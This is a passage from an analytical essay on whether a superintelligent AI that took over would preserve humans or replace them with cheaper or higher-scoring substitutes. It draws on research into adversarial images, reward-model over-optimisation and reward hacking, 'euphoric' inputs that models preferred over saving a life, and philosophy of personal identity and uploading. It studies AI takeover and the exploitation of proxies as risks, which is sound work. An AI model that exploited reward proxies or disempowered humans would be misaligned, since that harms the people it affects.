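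Needing few resources does not help real humans against an unbounded preference either. Suppose an AI sets aside a billionth of the reachable resources for human-like beings and wants as many of them as possible. If the resources lost to delay come out of this share, waiting a month for us would use up 1.7% of it. At the 38 watts per mind that Bostrom's figures imply, that 1.7% could power nearly 2 × 10³⁴ emulated people. The AI would wait only if it valued each person now alive more than about 2 × 10²⁴ emulated people.

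## What happens when a learned concept is pushed to its maximum

In the value version of the cheap-substitute argument, what best fits an AI's description of a flourishing human is not an ordinary human. Researchers can already search for whatever scores highest on a concept that a neural network has learned. The results are often strange, though how strange depends on the network and on the options searched.

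### How the search works

Suppose a network has learned to recognise dogs. It takes in a picture *x*, which is a long list of pixel values, and puts out a score *f(x)* for how doglike the picture is. During training, engineers keep the pictures fixed and adjust the network until its scores are right. Activation maximisation does the reverse, keeping the network fixed and adjusting the picture:

1. Start from random noise or an ordinary photograph.
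2. Work out, for every pixel, how much a small change in its value would raise or lower the score.
3. Change all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the score.
4. Repeat until the score stops rising.

Each round replaces *x* with *x* + *η*∇*f(x)*, where ∇*f(x)* is the list of effects from step 2 and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the change. Words cannot change by small amounts, so researchers working with text swap one word at a time, pick the best of a huge number of scored candidates, or train a second model to write high-scoring text.

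Training corrects a network's scores only on pictures like those in its training set. Almost every possible arrangement of pixels looks like static, and the search can reach those arrangements too. A similar weakness makes adversarial examples possible. These are inputs altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misjudges them. In one early case, a tiny change to a photograph of a lion made a network label it a library.

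### Pictures that classifiers rate highly

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for the images that AlexNet, a classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs, scored highest in each of its 1,000 categories. They mostly used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best image so far for each category, makes a random change to one of them, and uses the result to replace the best image in any category where it scores higher.

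When the algorithm changed pixels independently, it produced static. After 20,000 rounds, AlexNet's confidence was at least 99% in 45 of the categories, but the median was only about 22%. With a drawing method that favours symmetry and repetition, the median was 88% after 5,000 rounds. That was about the same as for real photographs, although nobody would have recognised the objects without seeing the labels.

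Once you know the label, you can often see why AlexNet chose it. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. The search needed to produce only the features that distinguish a category, not everything its members typically have. It often repeated those features, and AlexNet's confidence usually fell slightly when the researchers removed some of the copies. The same drawing method had produced images that both people and AlexNet could identify when people chose which ones to keep, so it was capable of making recognisable pictures.

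A concept of "human" might have the same gap. Laughter and conversation distinguish us from other animals, but breathing doesn't, so a being that only laughed and talked might fit the concept very well.

An AI might prefer fake humans because they take fewer resources or because they satisfy it more, and these images better support the first reason. A classifier's confidence cannot exceed 100%, so a fake image can score as high as a good photograph but hardly any higher. If an AI's satisfaction has a similar ceiling, its main reason to prefer fake humans would be the resources they save.

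Teaching a network to reject such fakes is hard. Nguyen and colleagues retrained a network that read handwritten digits, adding a separate category for the fooling images. The network learned to spot those images, but the algorithm still found new ones that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining.

A different kind of training gives much more faithful results. Ordinary training minimises a network's average error *L(x, y)* on images *x* with labels *y*. Adversarial training minimises the average of

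max *L(x + δ, y)*,

where the maximum is over all changes *δ* too small for people to notice. The network therefore has to rely on features that such changes cannot disturb. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, maximised the category scores of a network trained this way and got recognisable animals and objects. On Inception Score, which rewards images that another classifier labels confidently, their pictures scored 259, against 233 for the best image generator of the time and 332 for real photographs.

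However, they did far worse than the generator on a measure of how closely a set of images resembles real ones, scoring 36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues explained that their pictures were still essentially adversarial examples, which tend to make other classifiers confident too. It also helped that their search began from random images with the same overall statistics as real photographs of the category and could move only a limited distance from those starting images.

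The robust network labelled only 45% of images correctly, compared with 57% for AlexNet, but the images it scored highest were more faithful to the concepts it had learned. A network's accuracy on ordinary examples is therefore a poor guide to what its highest-scoring example would look like. A superintelligence could be extremely good at telling humans from everything else and still have a strange idea of the perfect human.

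### When the score stands for human approval

Reward models are closer to an AI's values than image classifiers are. A reward model is a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to score new answers, and developers use those scores to train chatbots. Pushing the score too far can make the answers worse, an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

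Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and test smaller "proxy" models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating *n* answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest.

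The true score first rose and then fell. If *d* is the distance that optimisation has moved the answers from the original model's (the square root of a standard measure called KL divergence), the true score for best-of-*n* follows

*R(d)* = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. The score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*, and at twice that distance it is back where it started. If the peak came at the best of 32 answers, for example, all the benefit would be gone by about the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted what happened at 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better results.

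The search must have caused the fall by finding answers that the proxy systematically overrated. If the proxy's errors were just independent noise of the usual kind, harder optimisation would bring smaller and smaller gains but never a loss.

The same problem appears in training methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning version of the formula to these methods. It also found that correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and might make it worse.

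Recent work has not found a general solution either. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that collecting fresh human feedback and retraining the reward model slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less. It also describes experiments with reward models that reason in writing before they judge. On validation tests, these did better than models that only gave a verdict. But optimisation could still exploit them, and once developers optimised against them, their advantage shrank and often reversed.

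Over-optimisation is not inevitable, because it depends on whether a proxy's errors favour the things that optimisation selects. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy which overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so optimising against it does no harm. The paper also mentions a prompt change that raised a model's score for giving well-aligned reasons from 23% to 80% by copying the expected wording, but did not make the model more precise at finding defects.

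### What reward models like best

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading open-source reward models with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer, between about 128,000 and 256,000 tokens per model. In two of the models from one developer, the highest-scoring answers were "LOVE" and "freedom". "Wonder", "hope" and "opportunity" also scored well, as did "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.

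These are sensible answers, but the winners became odder when the search had more freedom. In the smallest model, "LOVE" scored 4.6. When the search could use two or three tokens, it put the word between the pairs of asterisks that mark bold type, and the score rose to 9.0. "LIFE" with asterisks and a full stop scored 9.4. When the researchers removed the one-word limit, one winning answer scored 9.7. It included praise for authentic love, followed by "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" A reader can still recognize what raises the model's score, but this is not a good answer.

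Christian and colleagues also had the models rank more than 7,000 people, things and ideas from Wikipedia, and compared the results with votes by 12,515 users of a ranking website. "Unconditional love" came first in five models, but "Sports bra" came first in one and *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds and mathematics, in another. The models' rankings were much more similar to each other than to people's.

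Some of the differences concern the body. The website's users ranked "Breathing" about 17th, while its average rank in the models was 321st. "Sex" ranked about 70th among the users and about 2,000th in the models. Christian and colleagues suggest that models may miss parts of embodied life because they learn values only from language, although training models to avoid harmful content could also explain the result for sex. The users were not a representative sample of humanity, but these gaps are still a worrying sign for anyone who hopes an AI would learn from human writing that flourishing requires a body. People seldom write about breathing, so it might have little weight in a concept learned from their writing.

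### Searching a language model's own preferences

A reward model predicts what people will prefer. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, have tried to measure what language models themselves prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models repeated choices between pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They swapped the order of the options to cancel out any bias towards the first, then gave each outcome an average utility *μ* and a spread *σ* so that the chance of a model preferring *x* to *y* was

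Φ((*μₓ* − *μᵧ*) / √(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²)),

where Φ converts the gap between two utilities into a probability. If both spreads are 1 and *x* is one unit better, for example, the model chooses *x* about 76% of the time. The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*.

Mazeika and colleagues ranked outcomes they had written themselves. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), by Richard Ren and others, later searched for inputs that models would prefer to anything on such a list, and called the ones it found "euphorics".

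For text, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model to write whatever another model would rate highest. The top-rated text for Qwen 2.5 72B, a Chinese open-weight model, is a long list of pleasures that begins with "Warm sunlight filtering through leaves" and continues with children's laughter, fresh bread, a loved one's hand and a cup of tea. It ends with a string of near-synonyms for contentment, much as AlexNet's highest-scoring images repeated the same feature. In contrived tests, models chose the text optimised for them over saving a human life.

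*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a walk-through of the study, explains that the search for euphoric images began with random noise and adjusted it 500 times. For a version of Qwen 2.5 that can process images, the score started at about −2, passed that of the best natural image after about 75 steps, and levelled off near 4.5. The result still looks like static to people, but models describe such images as kittens, baby pandas, rainbows or a smiling woman holding a laughing baby. When the researchers ranked images together with 644 descriptions of events, the euphoric images placed above at least 97% of the descriptions, including one of a cure for cancer.

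The models also learned to seek these images out. The researchers had three models choose 100 times among four unlabelled options, each of which showed an image from a different set. The models picked the euphoric set 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The images also raised models' ratings of their own happiness from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, although the search had used only choices between pairs. An image made for one model had little or no effect on another, which suggests that each search exploited the quirks of a particular network.

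In a newsletter, the Center for AI Safety concluded that blindly maximising AIs' preferences was unlikely to give people outcomes they wanted. But it is unclear how far preference scores measure anything that guides a model's actions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) offered models outcomes they preferred according to choice tests, and none reliably did better work to get them, though telling them to try harder did improve their work. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) found that models' stated preferences often matched their behaviour in a virtual environment. The match was closer in some models than in others, and small changes to the set-up altered the answers.

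Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, also questions what the researchers measured. They inserted transcripts of conversations into a model's context as though it had taken part in them, then asked which had made it happier. A model could answer by judging which conversation was better, or by playing a character, without being in any state like pleasure. The cheap-substitute argument depends heavily on whether the model would act on its answer, but not on whether it feels anything. The preferences in these studies were also mostly about the model's own experiences, not about human flourishing.

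### Taking a concept apart

Critics of the hope that AIs would be nice to us use an analogy to explain why the best fit to a concept might be worthless to us. Someone who loves their country's culture would probably still change a great deal if they could rewrite every detail, keeping what they liked and dropping the rest. Other people who loved the original might find the new culture abhorrent. In the same way, an AI that liked humans could break the idea of a human into parts and build something that had all the parts it liked but was not human at all.

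Suppose an AI's liking for humans depends on three features, such as cheerfulness, conversation and friendship, and we also care about a fourth, such as living in the real world. Real people have moderate amounts of the first three. An optimiser would raise those as far as it could, and set the fourth to whatever used the fewest resources or suited its other goals. The result would satisfy the AI's preference better than any real person, but might lack something we consider essential. This could happen even if the AI knew that we care about living in the real world, because it might not care about that itself.

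The studies support part of this. A search that produces a baseball's stitching without the ball, or a word of praise in bold type, has kept the features that count and neglected the rest. But the result need not be alien. The euphoric text for Qwen describes a pleasant afternoon that many people would enjoy. It is disturbing because the model preferred it to saving somebody's life.

These critics accept friendship as a counterexample. Most people would not take their friends apart and rebuild them to suit their own tastes, even with unlimited power. One critic attributed this to thousands of years in which people pushed back when others cared for them badly, and doubted that anyone could correct an AI's care in the same detail. On this view, an AI's care for us would be more like the care people have for cultures or animals.

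### Would the AI notice the fake?

In most of these experiments, researchers search for weaknesses in a network that cannot change or investigate anything. An AI acting in the world could examine a proposed substitute from many angles, check what it was made of, and update its concept. This is a good objection, especially to the evidence from euphoric images. A model that sees static as a woman holding a baby has misidentified the image, but its liking for mothers and babies may be ordinary. A superintelligence that had built a device to produce static would know that the result was not a baby.

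This objection is weaker against the text results, since the models could read every word of the scene they chose. Noticing a fake also protects us only if the AI prefers the real thing. If it prefers whatever scores highest on its learned concept, the winner isn't a fake to the AI, just as sugar-free chocolate isn't a fake to someone who only wants sweetness.

Much depends on which concept an AI's preference refers to. A superintelligence would need an accurate concept of humans to predict and outwit us. If its preference referred to that concept, only very lifelike stand-ins would satisfy it. But if training had attached the preference to a cruder concept, such as a rough sense that people seem happy, learning more about humans would not correct the preference. The preference might also change as the AI reflected on it.

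The robustness results are encouraging because they show that training can bring the inputs a network scores highest closer to the ones people would pick. But adversarial training protects a network only against the small changes that its trainers chose, whereas a superintelligence designing a substitute for humanity could change anything. Robustness could also rule out the most worthless substitutes and still leave simulated humans. A lifelike one might satisfy an AI with an excellent concept of what people are like, just as a convincing picture of a dog gets a high score from a network trained to recognise dogs.

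### "Nicely being nice"

Another reply is that a kind AI would not maximise its kindness score at all. A kind person's kindness affects which plans occur to them and which ones they reject, including plans for changing their own values. They do not search for the action that would make them feel as kind as possible. If they realised that replacing their neighbours with more likeable beings would please them more, they would be horrified, because they would also foresee what it would do to the neighbours.

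This account is plausible for people and may be a good one for some AIs. It means that an agent won't necessarily look for a strange optimum just because one exists. A parent might find some conceivable child more delightful than their own, yet have no interest in finding out what that child would be like.

But an agent can end up with a strange optimum without wanting one. In the best-of-*n* experiments, picking the top answer from a large enough set exploited the proxy's errors, even though the language model wasn't trying to. An AI that generated millions of plans for human flourishing and carried out the one it judged kindest might likewise pick a plan that exploited a flaw in its judgment. It could guard against this by considering fewer plans or stopping at the first good one, but developers reward AIs for finding better solutions, and the AI may search just as hard when it is trying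 to be kind.

The reply also depends partly on changing the preference, as Greenblatt's example of people sparing an alien species did. The nice neighbour cares about these particular neighbours. An AI that only wanted flourishing humans to exist could stop short of maximising that preference and still accept a good enough substitute that took fewer resources than real people.

### An experiment that could tell

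None of these studies tests whether a model would choose real people or substitutes that score higher on its preference when it knows exactly what each one is. Researchers could test this in a simulated world. They would first need a model with a preference for human flourishing that affects its behaviour, for example by making it work harder. From outside the simulation, they would then search for arrangements that scored higher on that preference than the world's ordinary inhabitants, and give the model the means to build them.

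The model would run the world for many steps, considering one plan at a time in some trials and the best of thousands in others. In half the trials, the researchers would tell the model that a search had designed the substitutes to exploit its preferences. Human judges would rate how well people had fared without knowing which trial they were looking at.

If the decomposed-concept argument is right, the model would replace more of the inhabitants as it considered more plans. The judges' ratings would rise and then fall, as in Gao and colleagues' curve, and explaining to the model where the substitutes came from would make little difference. If the model was nicely being nice, it would leave the inhabitants alone however many plans it considered, and once it knew where the substitutes came from, it would turn down ones it might otherwise have built.

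If the substitutes and the inhabitants required equal resources, the experiment would test the value version by itself. The researchers could then reduce the resources the substitutes required and measure how large a reduction changed the model's choice. A model might behave well because it recognised the test, and a superintelligence could search far more widely than any model in the experiment. A bad result would therefore be more informative than a good one, particularly if it got worse in larger models.

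## Caring about particular people, and whether copies would do

An AI could have an excellent concept of a human being and still replace us, because other humans might fit the concept as well as we do. It would have no reason to replace us if it cared about us in particular. If an AI wants you to flourish, making somebody else flourish does nothing to satisfy that preference, however few resources it takes. Care of this kind would defeat the simplest form of the cheap-substitute argument. But an AI that cared about you might still leave you without a body, because it might count an upload as you.

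### Wanting a sloop

The philosopher W. V. Quine explained the difference in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956) using a sloop, a small sailing boat. "I want a sloop" can mean that there is a certain sloop I want, perhaps the blue one in the harbour. Or it can mean that I want "mere relief from slooplessness", in which case any sloop will do. If ∃x means "there is an x such that", the first meaning is

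∃x (x is a sloop, and I wish that I have x)

and the second is

I wish that ∃x (x is a sloop, and I have x).

The first wish is about a particular boat that already exists, while the second is a wish to have some boat or other. Philosophers usually call the first kind of wish de re ("about the thing") and the second de dicto ("about what is said"). *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes several senses in which people have used these terms. Quine's sense is the one that matters for substitutes.

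An AI with de dicto care wants there to be flourishing humans, while one with de re care wants the particular humans now alive to flourish. If we all flourished, both would have what they wanted. But suppose one of us is replaced with an equally happy simulated person. The number of flourishing humans stays the same, so the first AI loses nothing. The second loses an eight-billionth of what it wanted, and no number of extra simulated people makes up for the loss.

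An AI with de re care places no value on invented humans as substitutes, so *v(s)* in the choice rule is zero. It would wait a month for us if it valued our flourishing at more than 17 trillionths of its resources, and a year if it valued our flourishing at more than 200 trillionths.

The AI could care about us in particular without knowing us by name. For example, it could want everyone alive on 1 January 2030 to flourish, and only particular people can fit that description. In practice, a preference for the flourishing of humans who already exist could protect us as well as personal affection would.

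The AI would still need some way to tell who was who, and Quine's paper shows how this can go wrong. Ralph has glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously and thinks he is a spy. Ralph also knows of a grey-haired pillar of the community, whom he once saw at the beach, and is sure that this man is not a spy. Both are the same man, Ortcutt. Quine's solution allows Ralph to believe of Ortcutt both that he is a spy and that he is not, without believing a contradiction. Similarly, an AI might care about you when it thinks of you as a living body but fail to recognise you in a brain scan, or the other way round.

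### Making things better for "humans"

Caspar Hare, a philosopher at MIT, applied the distinction to the question of what makes an outcome better. Räsänen (2023), in *Defending the de dicto approach to the non-identity problem*, retells Hare's story of Tess, a state safety officer whose seat-belt rules make road injuries less severe. A critic tells Tess that she has made things much worse for last year's accident victims. The critic argues that if she had banned seat belts instead, most of them would not have spent five seconds fumbling with the clip, so they would have missed the split-second coincidence that caused their accident.

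The critic is right de re, because those particular people would have been better off. But the victims were healthier than the people who would otherwise have been victims, so Tess made things better de dicto, and Hare thinks that was her job. Much good policy has to be like this. Nobody can plan for the next century's children as individuals, because the plan will partly determine which children are born.

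The philosopher David Boonin replied with a story about a doctor whose new practice has twice as many applicants as places. If the doctor's duty were to make "my patients" as healthy as possible, whoever they turned out to be, the doctor should accept the healthiest applicants. An AI that wanted "humans" to do as well as possible could satisfy that preference in the same way, by changing who the humans are. This is the value version of the cheap-substitute argument, except that the doctor does not kill the rejected applicants.

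Räsänen thinks we should sometimes choose people this way. He imagines a water inspector who has to send contaminated water to one of two districts. In the rich one, the victims' health would fall from 100 to 90, and in the poor one from 80 to 75. He would send it to the rich district, although this does more damage, because the victims end up healthier and the weakest people are spared. He argues that the doctor's case is different because the doctor is handing out benefits, not protecting people from harm. He may be right about ethics, but an AI would respect this distinction only if its preference happened to include it.

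Hare has also argued that caring about particular people leads towards impartiality. In a summary of his paper *The Ethics of Morphing* (2009), he explains that identity across possible situations is slippery. He thinks anyone who wants things to go better for particular people must therefore be willing to trade one person's losses against another's gains.

Imagine a long row of possible worlds. The first contains a boy called Jack. In each later world, the child in his place is very slightly different from the one before and slightly better off, and the last world contains a much happier girl called Jill. If no single step is large enough to turn one child into another, someone who cares about the child will prefer each world to the one before, and so prefer Jill's world to Jack's.

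A natural reply is that Jack disappears somewhere along the row, and someone who loves him can reasonably prefer the last world that contains him to the slightly happier one after it. This seems right, but it requires knowing roughly where he disappears. An AI that cared about each of us and improved us a little at a time might replace us all without ever taking a step it thought of as killing anyone.

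### Why people do not trade up

Love is the most familiar kind of de re care. *Irreplaceability and the Desire Account of Love* imagines that somebody offers the parents of a small child, Ada, another child in exchange, Eva, who is very similar and has every quality they value in Ada. Most parents would be appalled, but it is hard to explain why they should be. If you love someone for being funny and kind, somebody funnier and kinder ought to suit you better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on love calls this the problem of "trading up". Money is fungible, so you lose nothing by exchanging a $10 bill for two fives, and philosophers want to know why the people we love are not fungible in the same way.

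Grau's *Irreplaceability and Unique Value* quotes a 1974 passage in which Robert Nozick observed that love may begin with someone's characteristics, but that it attaches to the person and does not transfer to somebody who scores higher on them. In 1989 Nozick suggested that people in love form a "we", which each of them comes to see as an extension of themselves, so replacing the other person with someone better would destroy part of oneself. Neera Badhwar objected that such a person could never stop loving, whatever the other became, which would be more like addiction than love. Nozick's answer is also demanding for an AI, which would have to see its bond with eight billion people as part of itself.

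Other philosophers think a copy would not do because it lacks the original's history with us. For Niko Kolodny, the relationship itself is a reason for love, and a stranger exactly like your sister has never had that relationship with you. Grau also emphasises shared history. He imagines that your friend is moving for good to a planet just like Earth, and that an exact duplicate will take her place here. Most people would find this disturbing, though the duplicate has all of her qualities. Hichem Naar objects that accounts based on relationships have their own problems with replaceability, and he prefers to combine them with accounts based on a person's qualities.

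A shared past seems the most likely basis for an AI's care, because our civilisation made the AI and no substitute did. But a whole group can share the same past. Grau gives the example of Jimi Hendrix's guitars. A collector who wants one would refuse a perfect replica but might happily accept any of the originals. An AI that cared about members of the species that created it might similarly refuse simulated humans but keep only a thousand real ones, in which case nearly all of us would die. Sheltering a thousand people would probably delay the AI much less than sheltering eight billion.

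David Velleman's *Love as a Moral Emotion* (1999) builds on Immanuel Kant's distinction between things with a price, which an equivalent can replace, and things with dignity, which nothing can replace. Velleman thinks love is a response to the dignity of a person who already exists, so it is not a wish to bring about some result. He thinks it also involves refusing to compare the person with possible replacements.

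He therefore rejects the common idea that we are irreplaceable because nobody else is quite like us. If a job description is so specific that only one applicant fits it, that applicant is still replaceable in principle. By the same reasoning, if an AI had an extremely detailed description of humanity, substitutes would be harder to make, but the AI would not object to using one that fitted.

Velleman's account helps anyone who hopes that an AI could care about billions of strangers. He thinks we can value someone as irreplaceable because of something everyone shares, namely being a person, so the AI would not need to find anything special about each stranger. Critics complain that Velleman cannot justify loving one person more than another, but this hardly matters if the AI's care is supposed to cover everyone.

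A weak preference for our flourishing, however, looks very much like treating us as exchangeable for other things. An AI that would give up a billionth of its resources for us, and no more, has compared us with its other uses for them and decided how much we are worth. If it recognised our dignity in Velleman's sense, it would probably treat us as a limit on what it could do with its resources. This would be much better for us, but it is more than people usually hope for when they say that an AI might care slightly. Bagley concludes in *(The varieties of) love in contemporary Anglophone philosophy* that love always involves valuing someone as a particular individual, but that there are several ways of doing so. An AI might be able to value us in one of the less demanding ways.

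### Cohen's case for keeping what exists

People can also be attached to things they do not love. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something more valuable could replace them. Cohen, a socialist, does not mean conservatism in the party-political sense. He argues that we can value something as the particular thing it is, not only for the amount of value it contains. We can also value it for its connection to us, as a family might value a battered kitchen table. He also argues, more briefly, that we should accept some things as given instead of trying to reshape everything.

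Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains the essay, points out that the bias is not absolute. The bias works like a bonus *b* added to the value of whatever already exists. An AI with this bias would compare the value of real humans plus the bonus, *v(h)* + *b*, with the value of stand-ins, *v(s)*.

Even a small bonus would matter a great deal in the cost version of the argument, because it would break a tie in our favour. If the AI valued human flourishing at a billionth of its resources, a bonus of 1.7 percentage points would justify a month's delay. In the value version, the bonus would have to be larger. If real humans satisfied the preference to a degree of 0.9 and improved humans satisfied it completely, the bonus would have to exceed 0.1 by enough to justify the delay. If the preference were unbounded, it would usually outweigh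 the bonus, because the same resources could support so many more uploads.

Philosophers disagree about what justifies such a bias. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, compares three explanations and favours an "object-affecting" one, which focuses on what happens to the valuable things themselves. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that people who only want as much value as possible can agree with Cohen about many of his examples, because they can count a thing's history as part of its value. If Sass is right, an AI that valued our history might keep us even without a bias towards what exists. But it could then give us up for something it thought had more historical value, or keep only a few of us because it decided they had enough history for its purposes.

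### How an AI might come to care about us in particular

Soares wrote in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who ask this often wonder why the AI wouldn't care about "us-in-particular". Training might produce some such care. Human writing is full of people who mourn a particular person or refuse to leave somebody behind, and developers train chatbots to help whoever is talking to them. But most people alive today don't appear in any book and may never use the AI that takes over. One reader of an essay by Vladimir Nesov, a frequent writer on LessWrong, guessed that an AI trained on human writing would probably value humans in the abstract, and specific individuals "maybe or maybe not".

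Nesov is more hopeful. In that essay, *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he expects AIs to take almost all of the reachable resources but leave humanity a small but comfortable share, and he puts the risk of extinction at about 20%. He argues that a superintelligence need not fill the world with the best things it could create, because it could also aim to avoid coercing anyone. People would then keep some control over their lives because they existed before it took over, even if they weren't the best thing it could create.

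Nesov compares such a powerful AI to physics to answer the worry that it would leave us no real choices. Physical laws govern everything our bodies do, but they do not coerce our will. An AI could likewise control the world and still leave our decisions to us.

Nesov also asks how people would treat a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. If it already existed, and we could preserve it safely and with trivial effort, we would probably not want it to die out. As with Greenblatt's aliens, we would be sparing beings that already exist. But we would still have to care about the octopus civilisation enough to make that effort, and Nesov accepts that his argument works only if AIs care at least that much about humanity.

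Elsewhere Nesov suggests that, as a first approximation, respecting existing beings would mean not interfering with them at all. The AI would treat a person and their surroundings as a closed system, give it some computing power, and let it run. The next task would be to work out which outside influences could cross the boundary without corrupting the person inside. He thinks preferences describe this kind of respect poorly, because an agent that maximises a preference looks for any value it has missed, while an agent that respects boundaries only has to offer people acceptable options and avoid manipulating them.

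An AI that cared about particular people would not be satisfied with invented ones. But Nesov describes a person and their surroundings as a computation, which the AI could run inside a machine. His boundaries would protect a person from replacement or manipulation, but they would protect the person's body only if the AI thought that scanning someone without permission was itself a violation.

### Whether such care would last

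Christiano argued that AIs might respect the wishes of existing beings much weaker than themselves. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that it was possible, though unlikely, that an AI of roughly human ability would have this special concern for those who happen to exist. He expected that the concern would not last once the AI was much more powerful and had revised the concepts behind it.

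Habryka compared it to the wish for a continuous stream of consciousness, which seems clear while everyone has a single brain. If people could copy themselves, change their memories and run slightly different versions of themselves, it would no longer be clear what the wish required, and different people might resolve the confusion in different ways. He suspected that the concepts "existing", "agent" and "preferences" were equally confused. He thought that after enough reflection he might give no special weight to people now alive and consider this the kinder attitude.

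Christiano described the attitude Habryka expected as utilitarian, or at least impartial between existing creatures and their possible replacements. He said such impartiality was very rare outside utilitarianism. He did not believe that people would eliminate 99% of their kindness to existing beings if they had time to reflect. He also said that Habryka seemed to be making a claim about human nature as well as AIs, and that ordinary people would be sceptical of it.

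Habryka replied that impartiality was not the issue. Someone from a pre-modern society might find it strange that people in the future did nothing for the gods in the sky. Those future people would have stopped thinking that "gods" referred to anything real, without becoming harsher or more impartial. An AI might come to see our present ideas about caring for others in the same way.

This comparison is weaker than the one about copies. People stopped making sacrifices to the sky gods because they concluded that no such gods existed, but no amount of reflection will show that people don't exist. An AI is more likely to become unsure of what counts as the same person, or of what it means to care about one. Another participant in the discussion gave an example, perhaps as a joke, when he said that he felt obliged to respect the "artistic intent" of bacterial genomes, and that all bacteria should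 survive but become vegan. He offered this as proof that people can respect very weak beings, but it better illustrates Habryka's point that there are many ways to care about others, some of which the recipients might hate.

Greenblatt thought Habryka's view had an implausible consequence. If it applied to humans, most of us would, after enough reflection, let humanity die out and use the resources for something else, even if people wanted to go on living. Greenblatt could imagine shutting down spare copies of himself, but only because he would agree to it now. He expected that he would keep alive anyone who objected to being ended, and that many or most humans and aliens would do the same. He added that people might preserve some of their present values by making trades or binding commitments before they finished reflecting.

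He later guesses that an AI's ill will towards living people would become less specific on reflection, which raises the question of why its kindness would not. One possible reason is that existing people can say they don't want to die, while people who don't exist yet can't ask to be created. This gives a kind agent a definite wish to respond to, but it matters only if the AI cares about what people want.

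Christiano and Greenblatt have the stronger argument about humans, since most people show few signs of becoming impartial when they think harder. Habryka's doubts are more serious for AIs, because an AI could start with a cruder form of care than ours and then change its concepts far more than any human has. Its care for particular people might survive, but nobody can predict whether it would from how people behave.

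### Whether an upload would be you

If an AI cares about particular people, invented humans would not satisfy its preference. Uploads of those people might, depending on whether a person survives uploading, or on what the AI believes about this.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined travelling to Mars by teletransporter. A scanner on Earth records the exact state of all his cells while destroying his brain and body. It sends the record to Mars, where another machine builds a replica out of new matter. The replica remembers pressing the button on Earth and feels as though he has just woken up after a journey.

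In the second story, which Parfit calls the branch-line case, a new scanner does not destroy his body but damages his heart, so he will die within a few days. He can talk to the replica on Mars, who promises to love his wife and children and to finish the book he is writing. Most people feel that the man on Earth is about to die and that the replica is not much consolation. But the replica is the same in both stories, and the original body just lasts a few days longer in the second.

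Some people conclude that the teletransporter kills its passengers in both cases. Parfit concluded that we care too much about whether the replica is the same person. He thought what matters is that somebody will have the passenger's memories, intentions and character, and will have them because the passenger had them. He therefore thought that having a replica is about as good as ordinary survival, even for the man who is dying on Earth.

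An AI that agreed with Parfit could care about every one of us and still scan us all, let its factories kill us, and believe it had lost nobody. Grau's story of the duplicate friend does not show that this AI would be wrong, because the original friend is still alive on another planet, so the duplicate is clearly somebody else. After a scan that destroys the brain, no original is left to compare with the upload.

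The philosopher David Chalmers discussed uploading in *The Singularity* (2010). In destructive uploading, a machine scans the brain, destroys it and runs a copy on a computer. In gradual uploading, surgeons or tiny machines replace the brain piece by piece while the patient stays awake. If they replace 1% of the brain each month with circuits that do the same job, the whole brain is artificial after 100 months, but it is hard to believe that the patient dies in any particular month.

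This gives Chalmers an argument for optimism about faster methods too. If someone survives a replacement that takes years, they should survive one that takes hours or minutes, and a replacement that takes almost no time is very similar to destructive uploading. But he also describes an argument for pessimism based on copying that leaves the brain unharmed. The original is then still there, so the upload seems to be someone else, and destroying the original shouldn't change that. Chalmers did not settle the matter, but he was fairly confident that people would survive gradual uploading and considered it the safest method.

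An AI in a hurry might prefer destructive scanning to gradual uploading, even though it is less safe, because it needs only a well-preserved brain. Gradual uploading requires keeping people alive and working on each brain while it runs. An AI that was unsure about identity might put everyone in shelters first and upload them slowly later, but building the shelters would take time.

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of professional philosophers, 54% accepted or leaned towards the view that uploading, which replaces someone's brain with a digital emulation, would be death. A little over a quarter favoured survival. Respondents were more evenly divided about the teletransporter, with about 40% favouring death and 35% survival. Some of the difference may come from doubts about whether a computer could be conscious, since the person who steps out of the teletransporter has an ordinary brain.

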